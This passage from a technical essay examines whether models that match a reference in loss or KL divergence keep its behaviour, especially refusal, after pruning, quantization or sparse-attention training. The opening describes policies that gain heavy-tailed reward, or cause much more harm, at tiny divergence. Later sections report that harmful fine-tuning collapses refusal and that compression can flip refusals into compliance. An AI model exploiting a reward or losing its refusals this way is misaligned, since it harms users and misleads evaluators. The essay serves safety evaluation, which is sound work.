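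How far the average score can move depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential. The new model's mean score can then be arbitrarily large even when its KL divergence from the starting model is arbitrarily small. Suppose the starting model exceeds t with probability 1/t³. If the new model exceeds 1,000 once in a thousand replies, where the starting model did so once in a billion, the average score rises by at least about 1 and the divergence is about 0.013 nats. If the new model instead exceeds a million once in a million replies, the average again rises by at least about 1, but the divergence is only about 0.00003 nats.

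If the probability of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, the move to 1,000 would require a divergence of about 0.99 nats. For light-tailed distributions like this one, Kwa and colleagues prove that the mean must approach its original value as the divergence goes to zero. They extend the heavy-tailed result to models that generate text token by token.

The proof also applies to quantities other than reward. If the harm done by replies is heavy-tailed, a model can stay very close to its reference in KL divergence and still do much more harm on average. The refusal rate lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot have a heavy tail, and a small enough divergence over whole replies to harmful requests limits how far it can move.

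The direction of the divergence also matters. Kwa and colleagues weight it by the new model's probabilities, as is usual in reinforcement learning. The definition used for comparing a restructured model with its reference, KL(P‖Q), weights it by the reference model's probabilities, so new behaviour adds less to the divergence. Suppose a harmful opening has probability 1 in 10,000 in the reference model and 1 in 20 in the restructured one. The divergence is 0.26 nats when weighted by the new model's probabilities, but only 0.05 when weighted by the reference model's. With the reference model's weighting, a new behaviour can be given probability α with a divergence of at most −ln(1 − α), which is about α for small α. The mean can then grow without bound even when the tails are light.

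Kwa and colleagues prove that policies with this failure exist, but say that training might not find them. They think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow. The reward models they tested also looked mostly light-tailed, which makes the failure less likely.

### The case for continuity

A similar caution applies to refusal. The ε/p bound describes the worst case, in which all the permitted change falls on one slice, and there are good reasons to expect that this often won't happen.

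To refuse a harmful request, a transformer must parse it and recognise what it is about, and it uses many of the same weights and internal features for harmless text. Training that preserves ordinary predictions therefore also preserves much of what refusal depends on. A network's output probabilities also vary continuously with its weights, so a small enough change in the weights changes the probabilities only slightly on every input, including inputs that no corpus contains.

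Experiments with random changes support this. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added random noise to the weights of four open chat models and tested them on 80 harmful requests. Refusal held steady within a region around the original weights, which they call a safety basin, and then collapsed almost in a single step. Capability declined gradually from the start. If restructuring acted like random noise, a matched loss would be fairly reassuring, because the loss should rise before refusal fails. But the loss would not show where the basin ends, and the models still wrote fluently after they had stopped refusing.

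Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found similar basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge when they scored answers as right or wrong. The same landscape was smooth when they measured likelihood instead. Larger models had wider basins. Noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B inside the basins all refused to help with hacking, though they worded the refusal differently.

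Training does not move weights at random, however. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction, the smallest step they plotted destroyed every capability. The direction taken by fine-tuning on harmful examples is more worrying for loss matching, because refusal collapsed quickly along it while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. Shared weights evidently do not tie refusal to capability in every direction. Structural fine-tuning on ordinary text is not aimed in that harmful direction, but a constraint on average loss would do little to prevent movement along it.

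To turn continuity into a guarantee, one would have to know how sensitive the slice itself is. Tran and colleagues bound a group's extra loss after pruning by

‖g‖ d + ½ λ d² + smaller terms

where d is the distance the weights have moved, g is the group's own gradient and λ is the largest curvature of its loss. Both g and λ have to come from the slice, because the average can be flat where the slice is steep. The terms left out are small only if d is small. Zhang tried another route, multiplying together limits on how much each layer can amplify an error, and got a bound too loose to say anything.

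Chen and colleagues do prove a guarantee, for a model that adds fresh random noise to its weights whenever someone uses it. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the model's expected safety score is s, then after the weights move a distance d the expected score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B they use σ = 0.003 and s = 0.9. At a distance of 0.003 the guaranteed score is 0.61, and at 0.01 it is 0.02, which is practically no guarantee. Ordinary fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset moved the weights by 0.25 or 3.14, depending on the learning rate, and the official long-context version of the model lies 152 away. Random noise of length 251 leaves refusal largely intact, so the guarantee is extremely pessimistic about typical directions. But it is the only one of these figures that covers every direction.

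With sparse attention, the distance between weights no longer measures the whole change, because Draye and colleagues' gates alter what the model computes before training changes any weights.

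## Do models with equal loss behave alike on new kinds of input?

Matching the average loss doesn't constrain what a restructured model does with inputs absent from the corpus, so its behaviour on them could differ from the original's. To test whether models with equal loss actually behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, researchers need many such models, and the simplest way to get them is to train the same model many times.

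D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied image classifiers, medical models and language models in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning test data from the same source as the training data. Developers who test only on held-out data cannot tell these models apart, so chance determines which one they deploy.

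The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic forecast. In the standard model, each infected person infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days, so infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D. The pairs (β = 0.3, D = 10) and (β = 1.2, D = 1) both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the first weeks of data equally well. But the first epidemic peaks with 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 1.5%. (These values are invented; the peaks in the paper's simulations were orders of magnitude apart.) The early data fix only the difference β − 1/D, so the fitting program's starting guess for D determines the forecast.

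### The same training with a different seed

Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of *distribution shift*, where the data a model is used on differ from its training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a classifier of skin lesions that relied on ink marks around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The marks improved predictions on the training data, so any model trained to do its best there would have used them, and would then do badly on unmarked skin. Retraining the classifier would reproduce the defect. When a failure comes from underspecification, retraining produces models that fail to different degrees, and some may not fail at all.

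D'Amour and colleagues therefore retrained each model several times, changing little except the random seed, which determines such things as the initial weights and the order of the training data. After checking that the copies scored nearly the same on the ordinary test, they applied *stress tests*, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover. Some stress tests measure performance on a single subgroup, some use altered or newly collected data, and some change one detail of an input and compare the outputs. A drop of ten points in every copy means that the new data are harder, whereas drops of two points in some copies and twenty in others mean that the training did not determine that behaviour.

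One experiment used ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies shared the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random initialisation before fine-tuning. Their accuracy varied more on 287 photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the 3,712 photographs of the standard test. The difference was larger than the smaller test set would be likely to produce by chance (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had almost identical calibration (the match between predicted risk and actual disease) on all four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

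For language, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, five times on the same text and fine-tuned each version 20 times. One task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test. The stress test used sentences whose wording determines the answer regardless of the pronoun's gender. D'Amour and colleagues measured how much each model's answers changed with the pronoun's gender, and correlated that change with the share of women in the profession mentioned. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, similar to the range of 0.31 to 0.55 that earlier work had found across quite different kinds of system. Accuracy on the ordinary test barely predicted how strongly a model relied on gender (rank correlation 0.08).

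The five versions of BERT already differed before any fine-tuning. On StereoSet, a test of stereotypes, their overall scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard at the time, even though those six differed in size, architecture and training text. The five versions' preference for stereotyped sentences over others varied more than their preference for sensible sentences over nonsensical ones, which is close to what pretraining rewards.

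D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result describes one particular set of weights, not an architecture or a learning algorithm. Likewise, a safety evaluation of a reference model describes the weights that the evaluators tested.

These were small models by today's standards, and the researchers matched them on accuracy rather than loss. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) applied the same design to models that predict the next token. They released about 7,000 checkpoints from new pretraining runs, which bring the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. A chat model can also meet more kinds of unfamiliar input than BERT. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the style of the prompts, the tools a model can use and the safety policy can all change between pretraining and deployment.

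### How much do the data leave open?

Changing the seed turns up some of the models that a training procedure could return, but probably not the most different ones. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, define a *degree of underspecification* that does not depend on which models happen to turn up:

degree = vol(H′) / vol(H)

H is the set of all models that an architecture can express. H′ is the largest subset of H in which every model has low error on the training and validation data, and any two models give different answers on nearly every input from a new distribution. The larger the ratio of their volumes, vol(H′)/vol(H), the more the outcome depends on arbitrary details of training. Teney and colleagues contrast H′ with Rashomon sets, which contain every model below an error threshold regardless of its behaviour on new kinds of data.

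The definition has a snag if one takes it literally. It applies to yes-or-no tasks, and there two models that both disagree with a third must agree with each other. No more than two models can then disagree pairwise on nearly everything, and two points have no volume. In practice Teney and colleagues use a looser measure, the number of models they can train together while forcing them to rely on different features. For each input they compute the gradient of each model's output, which gives the changes to the input that would affect the output most, and they add a penalty for every pair of models:

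penalty = cos²(∇f₁, ∇f₂)

The penalty is zero when the two gradients are at right angles, which means the models respond to different things. A second penalty keeps the gradients close to directions in which natural images vary. Teney and colleagues used this method to train three models to answer questions about pictures. The models gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data but relied on different parts of the pictures.

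They needed the penalties because training from different starting weights does not always produce significantly different models. D'Amour and colleagues likewise call their method conservative. If retrained copies all agree on a stress test, that is therefore weak evidence that every model with the same score would agree.

### Equal loss and different representations

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) compared models with equal pretraining loss. They used artificial text, such as sentences from a random grammar, because they could calculate its lowest possible loss, which nobody knows for real text. Every model that reaches this minimum gives the hidden words their correct probabilities.

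They produced models with almost the same loss in three ways. They continued training after the loss had stopped falling, they used larger networks, or they added an objective that was meant to spoil performance on later tasks while leaving the loss alone. For comparison they also considered a "lookup table", an imaginary model whose internal representation of a sentence is just the list of correct probabilities. They then trained a simple linear classifier on each model's representations to recover grammatical categories. On sentences from the random grammar, the results for two of these tasks were:

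| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the worst results, although its loss is the lowest possible. The spoiled model, with 235 million parameters, did worse on task B than an ordinary model with 9 million. Larger models beat smaller ones with the same loss by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points, depending on the kind of text.

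Liu and colleagues explain the differences by *flatness*. If one pictures the loss as a landscape over all possible weights, the models with the lowest loss form the floor of a valley, with steep walls in some places and gentle ones in others. The trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss in all directions, measures the steepness. Training works on small random batches of text, and each batch knocks the weights slightly off the floor. In language modelling the knocks never die away, because even a perfect model cannot be certain of a hidden word. Liu and colleagues prove that at the minimum the knocks are strongest in the directions where the curvature is greatest. This makes the weights θ drift along the floor towards flatter places, and for batches of one example the drift follows

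dθ/dt = −¼ ∇ Tr H(θ)

where H is the Hessian and the gradient includes only movement along the floor. The experiments fit the theory. On a third task, the ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and scored 55.7%, while the spoiled model had a trace of 19.3 and scored 50.2%, with a loss of 3.20 for both.

A small example with brackets shows why flatter models might do better on new material. The training text consists of balanced sequences of opening and closing brackets, with one bracket hidden in each. A network can find the hidden bracket by counting how many brackets of each kind remain, or it can fit the answers with a large number of random features. Both solutions reach zero loss, but counting is much flatter, and it also works on unbalanced random sequences, which never occur in training. Liu and colleagues prove that the flattest solution works on unbalanced sequences once its last layer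 has been fitted to a few of them.

Liu and colleagues' models made practically the same predictions on the pretraining text, and differences appeared only when the researchers trained classifiers on top of them. The results are therefore better evidence about how a restructured model will respond to later training than about how it will answer a request today, so they are less relevant to refusal than the table might suggest. On the two simplest kinds of artificial text, the researchers also drew the later tasks from the same distribution as the pretraining text, so those results do not concern unfamiliar inputs.

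Two papers from 2026 find the same effect in a milder form. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* compared models that differed only in weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small. Models with lower pretraining loss usually did better on later tasks, but some with similar losses performed differently, and in three of the five groups a model with a lower loss did worse than one with a higher loss. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* tested eight models with 150 million parameters. Those with lower loss generally scored better on benchmarks, but loss did not fully predict their ranking. The paper treats benchmark scores at this size as too noisy to rank methods finely, so some of the apparent exceptions may be measurement error.

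### The case for loss as a predictor

Models with equal loss usually perform alike on new tasks, with some exceptions. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) trained models of several sizes, using several ways of stretching a limited supply of text, and tested them on reading, common sense, mathematics, trivia and code. For each group of tasks, the results of all the runs fell on a single curve when plotted against validation loss, so knowing how a model was trained did not improve the prediction of its results.

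*LLMs on the Line* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for changes of architecture, which are closer to restructuring. If two training setups reach similar losses on the same pretraining data, they will also have similar losses on many other tasks. The comparison included Llama, a standard transformer, and Mamba, which has no attention and carries earlier text forward in a state of fixed size. This difference is as large as any in the restructuring methods, but it affected losses on the other tasks far less than the choice of pretraining data did.

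The companies with the largest models also rely on loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki goes further and proposes using it to set common limits on AI development. Pachocki's post links particular losses to particular abilities, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*. Productive step-by-step reasoning appeared at about GPT-4's loss of 0.91, and "transformative capabilities in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics" appeared once losses fell below 0.8. If abilities that seem to emerge suddenly actually emerge at a certain loss, two models with the same loss should have roughly the same abilities.

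OpenAI's own figures, which cover 13 models as Cotra and Denain describe, show that this has limits. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same loss in these figures, despite nearly three years of progress between them. A change of tokenizer may make the comparison less exact. That progress came almost entirely from what OpenAI did after pretraining.

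Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The base model's perplexity and the release date together predicted a model's score on a broad capability index with an R² of 0.90. At a fixed perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models were improving overall.

Loss does not capture whether a model refuses requests. Pretraining loss, as Kaplan notes, does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later. A developer can start from one base model, with a single pretraining loss, and train one chat model to refuse dangerous requests and another to answer them.

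### Does the pattern carry over to a restructured model?

The curves describe models whose developers were trying to lower the loss. A restructured model is instead trained to gain some other property, such as fewer attention links, while its loss stays near a target. A correlation found across ordinary models can be weak among restructured ones for a purely statistical reason.

If a benchmark score changes by 10 points for every 0.1 nats of loss, and individual models scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 3 points, loss would explain 99% of the variation in scores among models whose losses are spread evenly over a full nat. It would explain only 13% among models within 0.04 nats of each other, the tolerance for OLMo-7B, because these models differ so little in loss that other factors account for most of the variation. D'Amour and colleagues found correlations close to zero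 on many of their stress tests for much the same reason.

Models with equal loss may differ too little in capability to matter. The sparse version of OLMo-7B kept comparable benchmark scores, and the similarity between Llama and Mamba also suggests this, though *LLMs on the Line* leaves open whether another architecture could fit the data well and still break the pattern. Liu and colleagues' spoiling objective did break it while changing the loss by only 0.002, but it was designed to do so, unlike a penalty on attention links.

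A restructured model also starts from the reference model's weights, which should keep the two more alike than two models trained from scratch. Experiments with random seeds give a rough idea of the size of this effect. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers from scratch and fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger classifier from one shared checkpoint. On ordinary photographs, pairs trained from scratch disagreed on 24.5% of the images, and pairs fine-tuned from the shared checkpoint disagreed on 9.4%. On photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings, the figures rose to 50.9% and 25.3%. The larger classifier was also more accurate, which leaves less room for disagreement, so the shared start explains only part of the difference between the two groups. Even with a shared start, pairs disagreed about 2.7 times as often on the unusual photographs as on the ordinary ones.

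The BERT results allow a rougher estimate for language. D'Amour and colleagues compare how much the reliance on gender varied between the five pretrained versions with how much it varied among fine-tuned copies of the same version. That ratio implies that the pretrained version accounts for about a quarter of the variance in the pronoun task, and about 30% in a second task, on sentence similarity. The rest arose among models fine-tuned from identical pretrained weights. These percentages are uncertain because there were only five versions. They may also overstate the danger for restructuring, because BERT had to learn the pronoun task during fine-tuning, whereas a chat model already refuses harmful requests and only has to continue doing so.

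The counterargument is that restructuring, unlike changing a random seed, selects for an extra property. The closest match to restructuring among the experiments of D'Amour and colleagues comes from genetics. People tend to inherit certain genetic variants together, so a model that predicts pressure inside the eye can use any one variant from such a group almost equally well. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that each used a different selection of variants. The models performed about equally on British test subjects, but their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds, and the British results hardly predicted it (the rank correlation was 0.135). Sparse attention also changes what a model relies on to make a prediction, since the important links in the dense and sparse models barely overlapped.

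Selection in the genetic models was random, whereas a penalty on links consistently favours the solution that needs the fewest. This could matter a good deal for refusal. A rule that reacts to a few alarming words needs fewer links than one that takes in the whole request, and the two give the same result on most ordinary requests. They differ on harmful requests in innocent wording, and on harmless questions such as how to kill a process on a computer. Nobody has tested whether sparse training pushes a chat model towards the cruder rule. It might do the opposite, because simpler solutions sometimes generalise better, as counting brackets did.

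## How many single decisions change while the average holds?

A restructured model can also disagree with its reference model on ordinary inputs like those engineers use to compute the average, whereas underspecification needs a new kind of input to show up. If the restructured model gets one question wrong that the reference model got right, and another right that the reference model got wrong, its score stays the same. The terms for counting such changes come mostly from research on decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or parole.

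### Many models within one tolerance

Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950) presents several credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. According to Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, the statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the name in 2001 for the fact that many different models can reach similar error rates. The *Rashomon set* collects them. For a class F of models, a reference model M and a tolerance ε, it is

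R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(M) + ε }

where L is the error or loss on a chosen dataset. Researchers usually take the best model in the class as M. If M is instead the original language model, and F includes both the old and the new structure, then every restructured model that meets the loss tolerance belongs to the set by definition.

*Predictive multiplicity* is disagreement on individual cases among the models in a Rashomon set. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) credits Marx and colleagues (2020) with a set of measures for it. The two most useful here are *ambiguity*, the share of cases on which at least one model in the set disagrees with the reference, and *discrepancy*, the largest share of cases on which any single model disagrees with the reference.

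Suppose three models decide the same ten cases, and each is wrong about a different one:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Cases 4–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | wrong | right | right | right |
| Model A | right | wrong | right | right |
| Model B | right | right | wrong | right |

The reference model, model A and model B are each 90% accurate on the ten cases. Model A disagrees with the reference on cases 1 and 2, and model B disagrees with it on cases 1 and 3. Ambiguity is 30% because at least one model disagrees with the reference on three of the ten cases. Discrepancy is 20% because neither model disagrees with it on more than two.

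Adding more models with the same accuracy can't raise the discrepancy, because two models disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. But it can raise ambiguity. Suppose we add seven models, each wrong about a different one of cases 4 to 10. Every case then has at least one model that disagrees with the reference, so ambiguity is 100%, though every model is still 90% accurate.

Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that can change when an engineer deploys one restructured model from the set. Ambiguity is the share of people whose outcome depends on which acceptable model the engineer picks.

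### Seventy-eight models of reoffending

Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend after release. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 alternatives to it, using a tolerance of 0.01 on the error. Each alternative adds up whole-number points for facts about a person. On 1,881 people released in 2019, two randomly chosen models made the same prediction 91% of the time. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the people, so ambiguity within this group of models was about 30%, whichever model is used as the reference.

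Singh and Castillo also worked out the worst case. If K models have an average error of L, the average agreement between two of them is at least

1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

where μ = KL is the average number of models that get a case wrong and δ is the fractional part of μ. For the three models above, μ and δ are both 0.3, and the bound is 80%. Their actual agreement is also 80%, because no two of them share a mistake. If the 78 prison models were right about as often as the scoring rules from which the search started (64.6% on the test data), the bound for them is about 54%. They agreed far more than that, so they must have made many of the same mistakes, even though they gave quite different weights to the same facts. They disagreed mainly about people whose scores lay close to the threshold.

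Singh and Castillo suggest that the disagreement may have been low partly because, in every model, adverse facts could only raise the risk score and error rates had to be similar across groups. Earlier studies often found more disagreement among models that had to meet only a limit on error. A restructured model that has passed only a test of average loss is in a similar position to those models, although it has the advantage of starting from the reference model's weights.

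The result also depends on what counts as equal performance. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) examined risk prediction in medicine, lending and criminal justice. Ambiguity and discrepancy varied considerably depending on whether the competing models had to match in loss, in how well they ranked cases, or in calibration. Ganesh and colleagues allow for this by defining the Rashomon set with any list of measures and a tolerance for each. Adding a measure can only shrink the set. Fewer models match a reference in both average loss and refusal rate than in average loss alone, but even those can refuse different requests.

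### Variety as a resource

Some researchers see a benefit in a varied Rashomon set. If an attack fools a deployed model, its owner can switch to an equally accurate model that the attack doesn't fool, without training a new one. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this reactive robustness in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. They tested it mostly on small models such as decision trees, and also found that attackers can reconstruct the training data more accurately when they can see a more varied collection of models.

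Singh and Castillo used the variety to make the predictions fairer. They searched among models of nearly equal error for those with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups, then gave each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models assigned. This policy had higher balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on people who reoffended and people who did not) than the single model with the smallest gaps. An engineer could similarly make several restructured models with the same average loss and keep the one whose refusals are closest to the original's.

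That engineer would see only a tiny part of the set. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) note in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that researchers can list the whole Rashomon set for sparse decision trees and compute its ambiguity for linear classifiers, but that listing the whole set is computationally infeasible for more complex classes of model. A language model has far too many possible versions to check. If each of 7 billion weights can take sixteen values, there are 16 to the power of 7 billion possible models, a number with about 8.4 billion digits, and someone would have to measure the loss of each one.

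According to Frohnapfel and colleagues, the method that works for every kind of model is to train several variants and compare them. They think this can be enough to warn users of a high-risk system about individual cases where its predictions are unreliable. But a handful of variants gives only a lower bound on ambiguity and discrepancy. The figures below for compressed language models mostly compare one reference model with one altered copy at a time, so another copy with the same loss could differ more from the reference.

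### Flipped answers in compressed chat models

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* compared five chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with quantized copies of themselves. It counts a *flip* when an answer changes from right to wrong or wrong to right. Across six ways of quantizing and seven tasks, accuracy mostly stayed within about two percentage points of the original model's, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

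The results for Llama-2-13B on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, are typical. The original model answered 53.5% of the questions correctly. In the table, "activations" are the intermediate values a model computes as it runs.

| Quantization method | Change in accuracy (points) | Answers flipped | All changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit weights | +0.07 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| LLM.int8(), 8-bit weights and activations | −0.10 | 3.4% | 5.3% |
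| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | −0.14 | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | −0.15 | 6.4% | 10.1% |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit weights and activations | −1.31 | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit weights and activations | −1.34 | 8.7% | 13.0% |

The last column also counts changes from one wrong answer to another, which can't affect accuracy. With the two methods that round only the weights to 4 bits, accuracy fell by about one question in 700, while one answer in ten changed.

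Longer answers flipped more often. On multi-step mathematics problems, a Cohere model scored 69.5% both before and after 8-bit quantization, although 12.4% of its answers had flipped. Flips also increased when researchers removed parts of a model. As they dropped more of the last layers of Llama-2-13B, flips on MMLU rose almost linearly from the start, even while accuracy was unchanged.

The paper accepts that a user who only needs a certain level of accuracy has lost nothing if the task closely resembles the benchmark. In open conversation, however, the compressed versions of large models seemed worse than the originals. GPT-4, acting as judge, scored the original Llama-2-70B 7.43 out of 10 and its compressed copies between 6.80 and 7.23. Some compressed copies of the smaller models scored higher than their originals, which the paper attributes to noise in the judging.

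### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

It seems odd that damaging a model corrects almost as many answers as it spoils. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer spoils it, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer corrects it. A model that is right more than half the time also has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

Whether an answer changes depends on its *top margin*, the difference in probability between the model's two most probable options. A small disturbance can reverse a choice between options with probabilities of 0.36 and 0.34, but not 0.80 and 0.10. Wrong answers tend to have smaller margins. For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, the average margin was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers changed more easily.

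According to the published percentages, the 4-bit bitsandbytes copy of that model changes 81 of every 1,000 answers, while accuracy falls by only 8 questions in 1,000. The original answers about 632 correctly and 368 incorrectly. Quantization changes 5.0% of the right answers, so the model loses 32 of them. It also changes 13.2% of the wrong answers, or 49, and about 24 of these become right. By chance, only a third of the 49 would become right, but about half do because the correct option is more likely than the others to be the model's second choice.

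This balance is not guaranteed. When SmoothQuant damaged the base version of Llama-2-7B more severely, 28.5% of its answers flipped and its accuracy dropped by 8 points. The balance also requires enough wrong answers that can turn right. A chat model that declines 99% of harmful requests has hardly any, so almost every flip on such requests would turn a refusal into compliance and lower the refusal rate.

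### Noise that barely affects the loss

Individual decisions can change while average loss barely moves, because compression seems to act like symmetric noise in the log-probabilities, and such noise cancels out in the average. Even noise with a very large standard deviation of 5 nats would typically have a mean of only 5/√100,000 = 0.016 nats over 100,000 tokens.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* tested this on Llama-2-13B. As the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0 to 5, perplexity stayed at 5.70, but the share of tokens in the test text that the model ranked as most probable fell from 61.3% to 21.5%, and KL divergence rose from 0 to 5.67 nats.

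The demonstration exaggerates somewhat. A model's probabilities at each position must add up to 1, and the noisy values don't. Perplexity stayed exactly the same under so much noise, which suggests that the researchers did not rescale them. Rescaling would raise the loss, and on text sampled from the original model the increase would equal the full KL divergence. At a standard deviation of 1 nat, that divergence was 0.20 nats, enough to raise perplexity from 5.70 to about 7. So matched loss does rule out very large random disturbances. The paper calls the noise an analogy and leaves open how accurately it represents compression.

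Small disturbances still get through, because a decision can change at almost no cost in loss. Say the reference model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the restructured model reverses them. The most probable token has changed, but the KL divergence is only

0.51 × ln(0.51/0.49) + 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.51) = 0.0008 nats

If two options have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and restructuring reverses them, the more likely option changes, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats. A mean tolerance of 0.04 nats is fifty times that, so it would allow this reversal at every position in the text. Reversing 0.52 and 0.48 moves twice as much probability, but the divergence is four times as large, at 0.0032 nats, because for small changes KL divergence grows with the square of the probability moved.

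### Total variation and the number of flips

*Total variation* measures the probability that moves. At one position it is

TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where P and Q are the two models' probabilities and the sum runs over the vocabulary. It lies between 0, for identical predictions, and 1, for predictions with nothing in common. In the earlier example, the reference model continued "I really like" with "chocolate", "music" and "you" at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the restructured model had 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The total variation is ½ (0 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, because a fifth of the probability has moved from "music" to "you".

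Felicio measured both divergences and the flip rate on 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The alterations included quantization, pruning, layer removal and random noise. A flip is a position in a text where the most probable next token changes. The original and the altered copy read the same text, so an early flip cannot cause later ones. The ratio of the flip rate to the mean total variation had a median of 1.05 and lay between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. A mean total variation of 0.03 therefore means that roughly 3% of next-token decisions have changed.

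The share of probability that moves and the share of decisions that flip match only over many positions. A simplified case, in which just two tokens compete at each position, shows why. At a single position, a fall in the top token's probability from 0.9 to 0.7 moves a fifth of the probability without changing the decision, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 moves only a fiftieth and flips it. Let g be the gap between the two tokens' log-probabilities. Suppose that gaps are spread evenly, with a share ρ of all positions for each nat of gap, and that the altered model shifts every gap by a small amount d, half the time up and half the time down. A decision flips if its gap is smaller than d and the shift narrows it, which happens at a share ρd/2 of the positions. At a position with gap g, the probability that moves is about d × σ(g) × σ(−g), where σ is the logistic function from the attention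 gates. Summed over all gaps, this also comes to ρd/2.

In real text, unlike in this picture, small gaps are more common than large ones, which adds flips. Tokens outside the top two also gain or lose probability, which adds total variation. Felicio found that these effects largely offset each other.

KL divergence converts into flips less reliably. Since it grows with the square of the disturbance, flips grow with its square root:

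flip rate ≈ κ √KL

The factor κ ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts. At a mean KL divergence of 0.04 nats, equal to the loss tolerance for OLMo-7B, between 2.6% and 11.3% of next-token decisions would change.

Much of this range comes from averaging KL before taking the root. Two 100-token texts can both have a mean KL of 0.01 nats, even if the models diverge by 0.01 nats at every position in the first, and by 1 nat at a single position in the second and agree everywhere else. At the rates Felicio measured, the first text would have about five flips, while the second can have at most one. Worked mathematics problems are more like the second text, because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. At the same KL divergence, they had roughly half as many flips as ordinary prose.

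KL divergence and flip rate can rank two altered models differently, which matters when comparing published figures. Felicio looked at pairs of altered models whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When both models came from the same original model and were measured on the same text, the one with more flips had the lower KL divergence in only 0.2% of pairs. Across different models and texts, the one with more flips had the lower KL divergence in 10.8% of pairs and the lower total variation in 1.3%.

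Felicio also wrote down predictions before collecting new data. On computer code, the ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models tested. It held less well for models outside the original study, falling to 0.91 on code for one of them. Felicio did not study fine-tuning and warns against assuming that the ratio carries over to it. The ratio relies on disturbances acting like random noise on a model's scores. Sparse attention training pushes a model in a definite direction for many thousands of steps, so its flips need to be counted directly. Counting them takes no more computing than measuring a divergence, since both require running the two models on the text.

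### Small divergence and steady accuracy

Other results make a small divergence look more reassuring. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* notes that developers usually recommend picking tokens at random according to their probabilities, so even an unaltered model's benchmark scores vary by about 1% from run to run. If a compressed model's scores stay within that variation, it is indistinguishable from the original on that benchmark.

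For small divergences, the share of its original accuracy that a model kept followed a straight line:

share kept ≈ 1 − α × KL

The slope α depends on the model. Methods built on this relation compressed four models to between 3.3 and 4.7 bits per weight while keeping at least 99% of their accuracy on average.

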